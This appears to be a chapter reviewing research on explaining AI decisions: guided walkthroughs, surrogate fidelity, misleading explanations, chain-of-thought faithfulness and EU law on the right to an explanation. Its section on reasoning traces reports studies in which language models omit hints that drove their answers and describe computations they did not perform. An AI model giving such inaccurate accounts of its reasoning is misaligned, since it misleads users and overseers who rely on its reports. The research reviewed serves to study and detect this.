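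The E-meter used a linear regression with a weight for each of 600 words. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. In the first study, 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version, and the group trusted both about equally. Some complained that the colours were distracting, although their scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ between versions.

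Both versions added up the same word weights, and neither took the whole context of the writing into account. Yet about a quarter of the people who preferred the plain meter said they liked it because it did. Hiding the detail had made the system look more capable than it was. The coloured version exposed mistakes, such as marking "isolated" as unimportant when a participant had used it for their most negative thought.

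In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students. Half saw the coloured words as they typed, and the others only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several were puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative, although this agrees with research linking frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four expected the overall rating to be a simple ratio of positive to negative words, so they thought the colours contradicted it. One of them later worked out that a strong word like "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Another student asked whether pressing the button again would show more, and was disappointed to hear that it wouldn't.

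That question inspired the layered design. The E-meter would first show only the rating. Pressing the button once would add a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words. Another press would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the remaining words, then how the developers collected the data or a summary of the model. A bank could explain a refusal the same way, showing first the missed payment and the debt, then all four contributions, and finally the whole rule.

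Springer and Whittaker did not test progressive disclosure, but Anik and Bunt (2026) did in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, a study of 32 people who read explanations of the data used to train an AI system. The main reason for using progressive disclosure is to reduce cognitive load, which it did not do effectively in this study, though participants felt that they learned more. They also preferred detailed explanations to short ones, even though these took more effort to read. The study was small and concerned training data rather than individual decisions, but it gives reason to doubt the common assumption that users want less information.

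### Finding the easiest next step

Layers work well when the explanation is a list of reasons of different importance. Some decisions instead follow from a chain of deductions, as when a program plans a hospital's shifts from rules about who can work when. Computer scientists call this a constraint problem because the solution must satisfy fixed rules. The rules are explicit, so an explanation can use exactly the ones the program used. But the full chain may be very long, and some of its steps may be hard to follow.

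Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, developed a way to find an easy route through such a chain. They used logic grid puzzles, in which the player works out from a few clues who ate which pasta, with which sauce and at what price. Each step of their explanations has three parts:

- E, the facts already established that the step uses;
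- S, the constraints it uses, which can be clues or general rules of the puzzle;
- N, the new facts that follow from E and S.

For example, if E is the fact that someone ate arrabbiata with farfalle, and S is the rule that each sauce goes with exactly one pasta, then N is that nobody ate arrabbiata with any other pasta. Every fact and constraint in a step must be necessary for the deduction. To find such a step, the program assumes the opposite of a new fact and looks for a set of facts and constraints that contradicts this assumption and cannot be made smaller.

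Many steps are usually possible at any moment, so the program gives each a cost that stands for its difficulty:

f(E, S, N) = base(S) + |E| + 5 × |S|

Here |E| is the number of facts used and |S| the number of constraints. The base cost is 0 for a single general rule, 100 for a combination of general rules, and 100 per clue for a step that uses clues. The arrabbiata step uses one fact and one general rule, so its cost is 0 + 1 + 5 = 6. A step that uses only one clue has a cost of 100 + 0 + 5 = 105. The program therefore takes every step that needs only one general rule before it uses a clue. After each step, it adds the new facts to the grid and searches again, because they may have made other deductions easier.

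Some steps are hard even when they are the easiest available. In one, the player must work out that farfalle does not cost $8, using the clue that whoever ordered rotini paid $8 more or $8 less than Damon. The program can expand this step into a smaller argument by contradiction. If farfalle cost $8, then Damon, who did not eat farfalle, did not pay $8. Farfalle would not cost $16 either, and the player already knows that two of the other pastas don't, so rotini must cost $16. But then the clue requires Damon to have paid $8, which is impossible. Each line of this argument must be easier than the step it explains.

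For nine puzzles from a puzzle book, the program produced explanations of 110 to 122 steps. At least four in five steps used a single general rule, and none used two clues at once. Every step that combined a clue with a general rule could be expanded into a simpler argument, usually two to four steps long.

The program chooses the lowest-cost step it can find at each point, which doesn't guarantee the easiest sequence overall. It also took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle, which is far too slow for live use. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2021), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, later found more efficient methods, which also guarantee that each step has the lowest possible cost under the cost function.

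A more basic weakness is that the cost function relied on the researchers' own judgement of what people find difficult. Bogaerts and colleagues measured the steps but did not test whether anyone understood them. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, a 2025 follow-up, examines which steps users prefer. Even a well-chosen cost function would leave the reader with more than a hundred easy steps, and the reader could agree with every one without understanding how the puzzle was solved.

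### Choosing which explanation comes next

A designer can guide a user through a random forest's prediction of illness by putting several post-hoc explanations in order, because the forest itself contains no chain of deductions small enough for a person to follow. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) observe that each explanation answers one question and raises another. They sort explanations by subject (a single prediction, the whole model or the data) and by what they show (the contribution of each input, the effect of changing an input, or how common an input's values are). Their grammar is a set of rules for which kind of explanation may follow another.

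Take the loan applicant again. A feature attribution has shown that debt lowered the score, so the applicant might next ask what a different debt ratio would have done. A "ceteris paribus" profile answers this by changing one input and keeping the others fixed. If z is the debt ratio in percent, this applicant's profile is

score(z) = 41 − 0.6z

The line reaches 40 only when the debt ratio falls below 2 percent, so paying off debt alone would be very unlikely to work. From here, the grammar lets the user move to a chart of other applicants' debt ratios or to the average profile across all applicants. Under the loan rule, the average line has the same slope as this applicant's. In a black box the slopes may differ, and comparing them would show whether the model treats this applicant unusually.

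Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate the process on a model that estimated the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's value at 38 million euros. The attribution shows that age lowered the estimate, and the profile shows by how much. The next chart shows that most players in the data were younger than Ronaldo. The model therefore had few older players to learn from, which affects how much a user should trust the profile.

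The grammar suggests routes but normally lets users choose their own, so the interface is exploratory. In their user study, though, Baniecki and colleagues used a fixed sequence. Thirty data-science practitioners, many of them undergraduates, checked a random forest's predictions of kidney injury for 12 hospital patients with COVID-19. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants judged whether the prediction was correct after seeing one explanation, again after two, and again after four. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was "definitely" yes or no.

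| Explanations on screen | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| One feature attribution | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| Added: profile of the most important input | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| Added: a second attribution and another profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Part of the improvement came because "I don't know" answers, which counted as incorrect, fell from 12.8 to 5.2 percent of all answers. Among the remaining answers, accuracy still rose from about 60 to 69 percent, a smaller gain than the one in the table.

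Nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the second explanation. The last two raised confidence by 5.9 percentage points but accuracy by only 2.2. For one patient, the share of correct answers rose from 10 percent to 53 percent, then fell to 33 percent. When Baniecki and colleagues asked about drawbacks, 15 of the 21 people who answered mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

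The study had no comparison group. Everyone judged the same model and saw the explanations in the same order, and nobody saw all four at once or got a second chance to think without a new explanation. The results suggest that several explanations are better than one, but they provide little evidence about whether showing them in sequence helped.

### Letting the user ask

A fixed order cannot cover everything a user wants to know. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposed that users should be able to ask follow-up questions, for example to get more detail about one group of people or to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets users ask such questions about any model that classifies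 rows of a table.

TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a command. If the refused applicant asked "What if I hadn't missed that payment?", the command would be roughly

filter(this applicant) → change(missed payments, set to 0) → predict

The system then runs the command on the actual loan model and puts the result into a prewritten sentence, such as "With missed payments set to 0, the model predicts a refusal." If the applicant then asks "And with a debt ratio of 25?", the question makes sense only with the previous one, so TalkToModel has operations that look up the last filter and the last operation in the conversation. Other operations find the most important inputs, generate counterfactual explanations or describe where the model tends to make mistakes.

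For each new dataset, a program fills in templates with the column names, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with their commands. The developers then train the language model on these examples. The model can output only commands that the system can run, but a command that runs can still be the wrong one for the question. On reworded test questions about credit, re-arrest and diabetes, the best version produced exactly the right command 64 to 77 percent of the time. For combinations of operations missing from the training examples, this fell to between 24 and 51 percent. When the command is wrong, a user may get a correct answer to a question they did not ask. They may notice, because the reply repeats the conditions it applies to.

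Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that explained the same diabetes model. They asked 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer five questions with each interface. If unanswered questions are counted as wrong, the health workers got about 49 percent right with the dashboard and 79 percent with TalkToModel. The machine-learning group improved from 46 to 94 percent. The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds.

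These are large differences, but most of the questions involved looking things up. One was whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient, which TalkToModel could answer directly. On the dashboard, the user had to find the right tab, select the patient and compare the bars. Nearly half of all dashboard mistakes came from two questions of this kind. The experiment shows that people find information about a model faster and more reliably by asking for it. It did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour afterwards without the chat window.

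People also ask about things that designers of explanations take for granted. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 participants pictures marked with the areas that had influenced an image classifier. Half then chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the others spent 15 minutes reading the explanations alone. Participants had to use the explanations to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. With one marking method, the chat group improved from 38 to 53 percent correct, and the readers from 37 to 40 percent. With an easier method, the chat group improved from 82 to 92 percent, while the readers fell from 81 to 79 percent.

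Many of the 397 questions in these chats were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the marking method works. A menu limited to questions about the prediction would have left these people unable to ask what they needed to know first. The result is encouraging for dialogue, but it shows what a patient human expert can achieve, and software may not do as well.

### Why steps might help, and how they can hurt

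The usual argument for explaining a decision in steps is that people can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. A complete explanation of the loan refusal contains ten numbers (the starting score, four weights, the threshold and the applicant's four values), while the first guided screen contains two. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that unstructured interactive explanations can confuse or overwhelm users. In interviews reported by *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users said they preferred guidance to seeing everything at once, and an expert complained of systems with "30 plots slapped down" in front of the user.

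Asking users to guess the outcome could help in a different way. An applicant who reads that a clean record would give 35 points may forget it, but one who has just wrongly predicted an approval discovers that they misunderstood the rule. The same kind of surprise reduces the illusion of explanatory depth.

But a guided sequence also lets the designer decide what the user never sees. The bank's five screens show years in the job only if the applicant presses a button, although this is the part of the rule that might disadvantage young people. A bank that feared complaints could leave it out, and the applicant would have no way to notice. Less suspicious omissions can mislead too. Someone who sees screens about missed payments and debt may conclude that income doesn't matter much, even though another 10,000 of income and a clean record would also have led to approval.

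Users can lose the overall picture even if the explanation is complete, because they have to put the pieces together themselves. The students who thought the E-meter's colours contradicted its rating had seen both the parts and the total, but misunderstood how the parts added up. A designer can reduce this problem by ending with the whole sum on one screen.

Guided steps also take time. Mindlin and colleagues mention earlier evidence that interactive explanations can improve objective understanding while making users slower and less satisfied. TalkToModel's users were faster, but they were compared with people using a crowded dashboard. Five screens and a quiz will almost certainly take longer than a short paragraph or a four-line score, and a loan officer with fifty applications to review may not put up with the delay.

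This makes many users likely to stop early. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and the loan chatbot described earlier let people leave after two explanations. An applicant who quits after the second screen may spend years building a perfect payment record and be refused again with 35 points. A careful designer would therefore put the most important warning on the first screen, for instance that a clean record alone would not have been enough. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) recommends keeping assumptions, worked examples and unusual cases in optional layers, which is sensible only if users can do without them.

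### Walkthroughs written on demand

Until recently, someone had to write every screen or template in advance. Mindlin and colleagues left free-text questions out of their system partly because they would have had to process around 40,000 phrases for each new dataset. A language model can now take a table of feature attributions and write a walkthrough on request, in the user's language and at the user's level, then answer follow-up questions. Each additional explanation costs almost nothing, so a bank could give every refused applicant a different one.

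Reliability is harder to ensure with a language model, which rewrites the numbers it receives and can get them wrong, than with TalkToModel's templates, which copy them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared texts by several language models with the attributions they were supposed to describe. Every model stated at least 90 percent of the input values correctly on every dataset. They made more mistakes about whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction, especially on German credit data. There, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, and the language models often wrote the opposite because these things sound bad. Such errors are particularly worrying because they make the explanation more believable and hide the odd patterns that a loan officer or auditor would most want to know about.

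Developers can catch many such mistakes automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes the text and another extracts each input's rank, direction and value from it. The system compares these with the original table and sends any errors back for correction. *DISSOLVR* (2026) presents a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. As a different kind of check, its developers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one, and the written explanations changed a great deal. This shows that the language model was using the numbers it received and not just repeating textbook chemistry, though it could still have described some of those numbers wrongly.

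A text can also leave things out even if everything it mentions is accurate. The clinical explanations in *NEURON* (2026) covered about 94 percent of the total attribution and scored 0.79 for how well they made sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the raw attributions. But *Quality Without Usefulness*, a 2026 paper on similar texts, concludes that they act as cues to trust the system and do little to improve decisions.

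All of these checks compare the text with a table of attributions, so they cannot detect an error in the table itself. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a language model writes before or alongside its answer, usually has no such table to compare it with. Walkthroughs written on demand are also harder to supervise than fixed screens, because a bank's lawyers can read five screens before any applicant sees them but cannot read 10,000 different explanations.

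## Does the explanation match what the model did?

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it agrees with what the model computes. The sum for the original loan rule has perfect fidelity because it is the rule itself, applied to one person. The fidelity of a post-hoc explanation can range from excellent to very poor.

Researchers usually measure fidelity by comparing outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as

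fidelity = 1 − the explanation's average error, with the model's outputs as the right answers

For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation and the model agree. If a simplified rule matches the decisions of a bank's model for 9,800 of 10,000 applicants, its fidelity is 98 percent. Fidelity is easy to calculate, but two rules can agree on nearly every decision for completely different reasons, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the model's reasons.

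### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

One common way to explain a single black-box decision is to build a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box only for cases close to the one in question. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* For the refused loan applicant, it would work roughly like this:

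1. Create a few thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data.
2. Run the black box on each of them and record the score.
3. Give each imaginary applicant a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the recorded scores, so that errors on close cases count most.

The last step looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

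Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an imaginary applicant, f(z) is the black box's score and π(z) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If only the debt ratio differs and σ is 5 percentage points, an imaginary applicant 2 points away has a weight of 0.85 and one 10 points away has a weight of 0.02. A cap on the number of inputs keeps the explanation short. The method doesn't use the black box's internal workings, so it works on any model. With text, it deletes random words instead of changing numbers.

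### A correct score and a wrong prediction

Suppose the bank's real model is secret and differs slightly from the loan rule. It deducts 15 points per missed payment if the debt ratio is above 30 percent, and 5 points otherwise. The original applicant has a debt ratio of 35 percent, so the score is still 20.

If all the imaginary applicants have debt ratios above 30 percent, the local surrogate will be the old loan rule, with 15 points off for each missed payment. It gives the applicant's score as 20, which is correct. Now the applicant cuts the debt ratio to 25 percent and stays in the job for two more years. The surrogate predicts

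20 + 24 − 15 + 18 − 15 = 32

and therefore a refusal. The real model gives

20 + 24 − 15 + 18 − 5 = 42

and the bank approves. Someone who believed the explanation might not have bothered to apply again.

Sampling more widely would pick up the change at 30 percent, but a straight line cannot represent a jump. The real model gives 36, 20 and 14 points to three versions of the original applicant with debt ratios of 25, 35 and 45 percent. The best equally weighted straight-line fit to these scores falls by 1.1 points for each percentage point of debt, nearly twice the real rate on either side of the jump. It also gives the original applicant 23.3 points instead of 20. The wide surrogate is somewhat wrong for all three versions, while the narrow one is exact near the applicant and wrong further away.

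Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear near the case. They suggest measuring the explanation's fidelity on the imaginary cases and showing the result to the user. This would reveal the wide surrogate's poor fit, but the narrow one would score perfectly because none of its imaginary applicants had a debt ratio low enough to show the problem.

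### Can a post-hoc explanation ever be faithful?

Rudin argues that better tuning cannot fully solve this. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every respect would be equal to it, and the bank could make its decisions with the explanation alone. So an explanation that is simpler than the model has to be wrong somewhere. Even at 90 percent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users who cannot tell which have little reason to trust any of them.

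Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that race mattered in the imitation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

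The argument about simplicity is correct for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but it applies less to narrower statements, which can be short and still exactly true. An example is "With a debt ratio of 25 percent and six years in the job, your score would be 42." An interface can produce this statement without a surrogate by running the real model on a changed application, as TalkToModel does. An applicant with six years in the job who tried debt ratios of 31, 30 and 28 percent would get 28.4, 39 and 40.2 points, and would probably notice the jump between the first two. But each answer covers only the case tested, so a user who never tried a ratio near 30 percent would not know where the jump was.

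Approximate explanations can be useful too. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the posts' headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A rough explanation is enough for a developer to see that something is wrong here, but a refused applicant deciding how much debt to pay off needs a more precise one.

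An unfaithful explanation is unfaithful because of its content, not because it is guided. The bank's secret rule is quite readable once someone writes it down, and a guided screen could state exactly that the missed payment subtracts 15 points because the debt ratio is above 30 percent, and would subtract 5 at 30 percent or below. A static page that printed the narrow surrogate would be just as wrong as a guided walkthrough based on it.

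### Unfaithful explanations can be convincing

An unfaithful explanation would do less harm if people could recognise it. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether law students could do so, using a model for bail decisions that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 students which inputs such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a set of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted.

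The researchers also generated three explanations that closely imitated these rules. Each of 41 students saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
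| Explanation with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted inputs | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but a difference between 9 and 88 percent is very hard to explain by chance. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons were mostly about whether the explanations mentioned race and gender.

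The trick works because a rule can often reconstruct a hidden input from other inputs correlated with it. This is the reverse of the COMPAS problem, because here the model used race and the explanation did not. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In the earlier example where everyone earned exactly 12,000 for each year in the job, an explanation based only on years in the job could match a model based only on income in every case. The explanation would score 100 percent on the usual measure of fidelity but give the wrong reason every time.

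This is good evidence for showing people the real model when it is readable, because most students who saw the actual rules rejected them. There is also a little evidence for letting people explore a model. The remaining six students could question the same model through an exploratory interface, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people is far too few to estimate a rate. The students also needed to be able to ask about race, which a fixed walkthrough from a dishonest designer would not let them do.

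Explanations that contain no information may still persuade people. In a 1970s experiment, psychologists asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed to a plain request and 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with 30 users of a diet app. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that the app needed their details because the algorithm needed them. A third learned that the app used the details to work out calories and nutrients.

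Participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and an app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in both the group given empty explanations and the group given informative ones. On a five-point scale, the median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanation, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with informative ones. The median ratings for whether participants felt they had understood how the app processed the data were 3, 4 and 4, in the same order.

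With ten people per group, the study's results are only suggestive. The empty explanations also included a claim about quality, that the recommended meal would give the best result, so they were not purely placebos. Eiband and colleagues simulated the app's recommendations without an algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. The study therefore compares two kinds of unfaithful explanation, empty and informative.

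A larger experiment found that explanations that don't match what the model did can lower users' trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had 286 people label tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's help. Some saw the four words that had influenced the classifier most highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. When the classifier was right 76 percent of the time, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.6 without highlights, 2.6 with the influential words highlighted and 2.2 with random words highlighted. When it was right 97 percent of the time, average trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either kind.

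Participants' behaviour did not match these ratings. When the accurate classifier was wrong about a tweet that participants had labelled correctly, 36 percent of those shown faithful highlights switched to its wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those shown random highlights and 6 percent of those shown none. These figures are rough because each person had at most about one chance to make this mistake, but they suggest that a faithful explanation can make a model's mistakes more convincing.

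*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) also found resistance when people judged whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. By contrast, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), a study of 589 participants, found that deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Those explanations argued that a headline or trivia statement was true or false, so they did not describe a model's own decision. Participants found them less credible when the argument was logically invalid.

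These mixed results most likely mean that people notice when an explanation makes no sense, but not when it doesn't match what the model did. Random highlights look odd to anyone who reads the tweet. The bail explanations looked reasonable, and people could discover that they were misleading only by comparing them with the model.

### Do reasoning traces show the real reasons?

Language models make this comparison harder. Their reasoning traces are text that a neural network generates. A trace can leave out things that influenced the network, even though it looks like a record of the computation.

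*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful trace. Suppose a bank asks a language model about a loan, and the trace lists a high debt ratio and a missed payment before concluding that the bank should refuse. First, the steps have to matter, so replacing the high debt ratio with a low one should be able to change the answer. Second, the answer has to depend on the written reasoning, not on something that had already settled it. Third, the trace has to mention every important cause, though not every internal calculation. Fourth, the steps should be logically sound, but Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly, and a faithful trace would then contain bad reasoning.

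The most common test checks whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that changed its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A", and select the cases in which the model switches to A. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The rates depend a lot on which language model judges the traces, and R1's rate is considerably higher when a newer model is the judge.

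Users often read only the final answer, which can reveal even less than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on 12 models with downloadable weights, examined cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8 percent, it acknowledged the hint in neither. With many newer commercial models, users see only a summary of the trace, which could also leave something out.

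*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to look for arguments for answer A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A. The trace would omit the hint but describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Anthropic also points out that the models could answer its questions without much reasoning, and that they might have to write down more of their real reasoning on harder problems.

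Some tests don't use hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checks whether models contradict themselves when a question is reversed. If a model answers yes to both "Is Ana a safer borrower than Ben?" and "Is Ben a safer borrower than Ana?", with a sensible argument each time, at least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason. Other researchers cut a trace short or remove a step to see whether the model still reaches the same answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts an error and checks whether it carries through to the rest of the trace. If the error makes no difference, the model was probably not relying on that step.

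Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step matters without changing the text. They stopped a trace at a given point, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the next step included:

importance of a step = chance of the original answer with the step − chance without it

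In one geometry problem, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and went on to look for a mistake. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. A reader could hardly have guessed which step mattered. Language models that Du and colleagues asked to pick out the important steps also did poorly, especially in traces that ended in a correct answer.

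Du and colleagues applied the same method to the hint test, asking a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58 percent of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. With a hint, only 15 percent did, and the model's answer matched the hint 95 percent of the time. In most cases the hint had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the hint might contain no step that affected the result. But a step with no measured effect can still be logically necessary if the model would reliably have written it anyway. Larger models might also behave differently.

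A few studies look inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Readers could not have detected the mismatch from the description alone, because it is coherent and gives a correct way to add the numbers.

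Many researchers still treat reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that used these traces, and 21.7 percent relied on the trace as an account of what the model had computed. Among medical papers, the share was 40 percent (14 of 35). A trace can be useful as an argument that people check, however. A loan officer can check whether the trace gives the applicant's correct debt ratio, but cannot tell from the trace alone whether the applicant's postcode affected the answer.

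### What the law requires

European law gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required.

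In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. Telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

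Even a bank with a readable model would therefore be taking a risk if it sent the applicant only the formula. The loan rule is short, and a court might not consider it complex, but the bank would do better to include the applicant's own sum and explain what each part means. Sending someone forty curves from a generalized additive model would almost certainly fail, even if the curves were faithful to the model. *No silver bullet*, a paper on interpretable models, similarly argues, on technical grounds, that even decision trees need explaining. Giving the applicant only the score would be worse. US credit rules require a lender to state the main reasons for a refusal and expressly forbid it from saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

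The guided walkthrough fits the Court's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation, and its slider provides the kind of what-if information the Court had in mind. It is weaker on the requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. A walkthrough based on the narrow surrogate would tell the applicant that a debt ratio of 25 percent and two more years in the job would still mean a refusal, when the bank would approve. It is hard to say that this describes the procedure the bank applied. Running the real model for each what-if question avoids the problem. The ruling sets no minimum level of fidelity, so it is unclear whether an approximation that was right 98 percent of the time would be acceptable. It also does not require banks to use inherently interpretable models.

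Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a human makes using an AI system's output, as when a loan officer reviews an application. It applies to certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, if the decision seriously affects someone and no other EU law already gives them the same right. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A short walkthrough fits this wording better than a complete formula does. The AI Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Refused borrowers will probably have to wait until then to rely on Article 86.

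## Which route helps users predict what the model will do?

An explanation can satisfy a court and still leave an applicant unable to predict what the bank would decide if their circumstances changed. Researchers have tested people's ability to make such predictions with readable models, black boxes and several kinds of interface, but have rarely separated the effect of the model from the effect of the interface. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) came closest to comparing the two routes directly.

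### One admissions model, four interfaces

The model in this experiment decides on applications to a master's programme. Cheng and colleagues generated 100 imaginary applicants from a public university's statistics, and two of the researchers sorted them into "strong reject", "weak reject", "weak accept" and "strong accept". They then trained a linear regression on these judgements, which produced a weighted sum like the loan rule, but with fifteen inputs, including test scores and grades.

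The 199 participants were online workers in the United States, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. Each saw one of five web pages. Four showed an applicant's details next to the model's decision. These pages differed in whether they showed a bar chart of how the weighted inputs added up to the decision or hid the calculation, and in whether users could change the applicant's details and watch the decision update or only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. The fifth page, for the control group, just listed the inputs.

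All of these pages used the same linear model, so hiding the chart turned a readable model into a black box, as hiding the weights did in the apartment-price study. The interactive pages let users explore without a suggested order or hints about what to try, so the experiment had no guided condition.

The test had twelve questions. Five asked for the model's decision about an applicant, or for the most promising of three applicants. Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as 15 more points on the verbal part of an entrance exam or 15 more on the quantitative part.

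In most tests of this kind, a correct answer may show only common sense, since nearly everyone would guess, for instance, that better grades help. To avoid this problem in the remaining three questions, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three inputs and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. A bank could do the same by calling years in the job "Factor X" and asking whether a rise from 4 to 9 would help. Only someone who had seen how Factor X affects the score could do better than guessing.

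The averages below follow from the regression results in the paper.

| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, calculation visible | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, calculation visible | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

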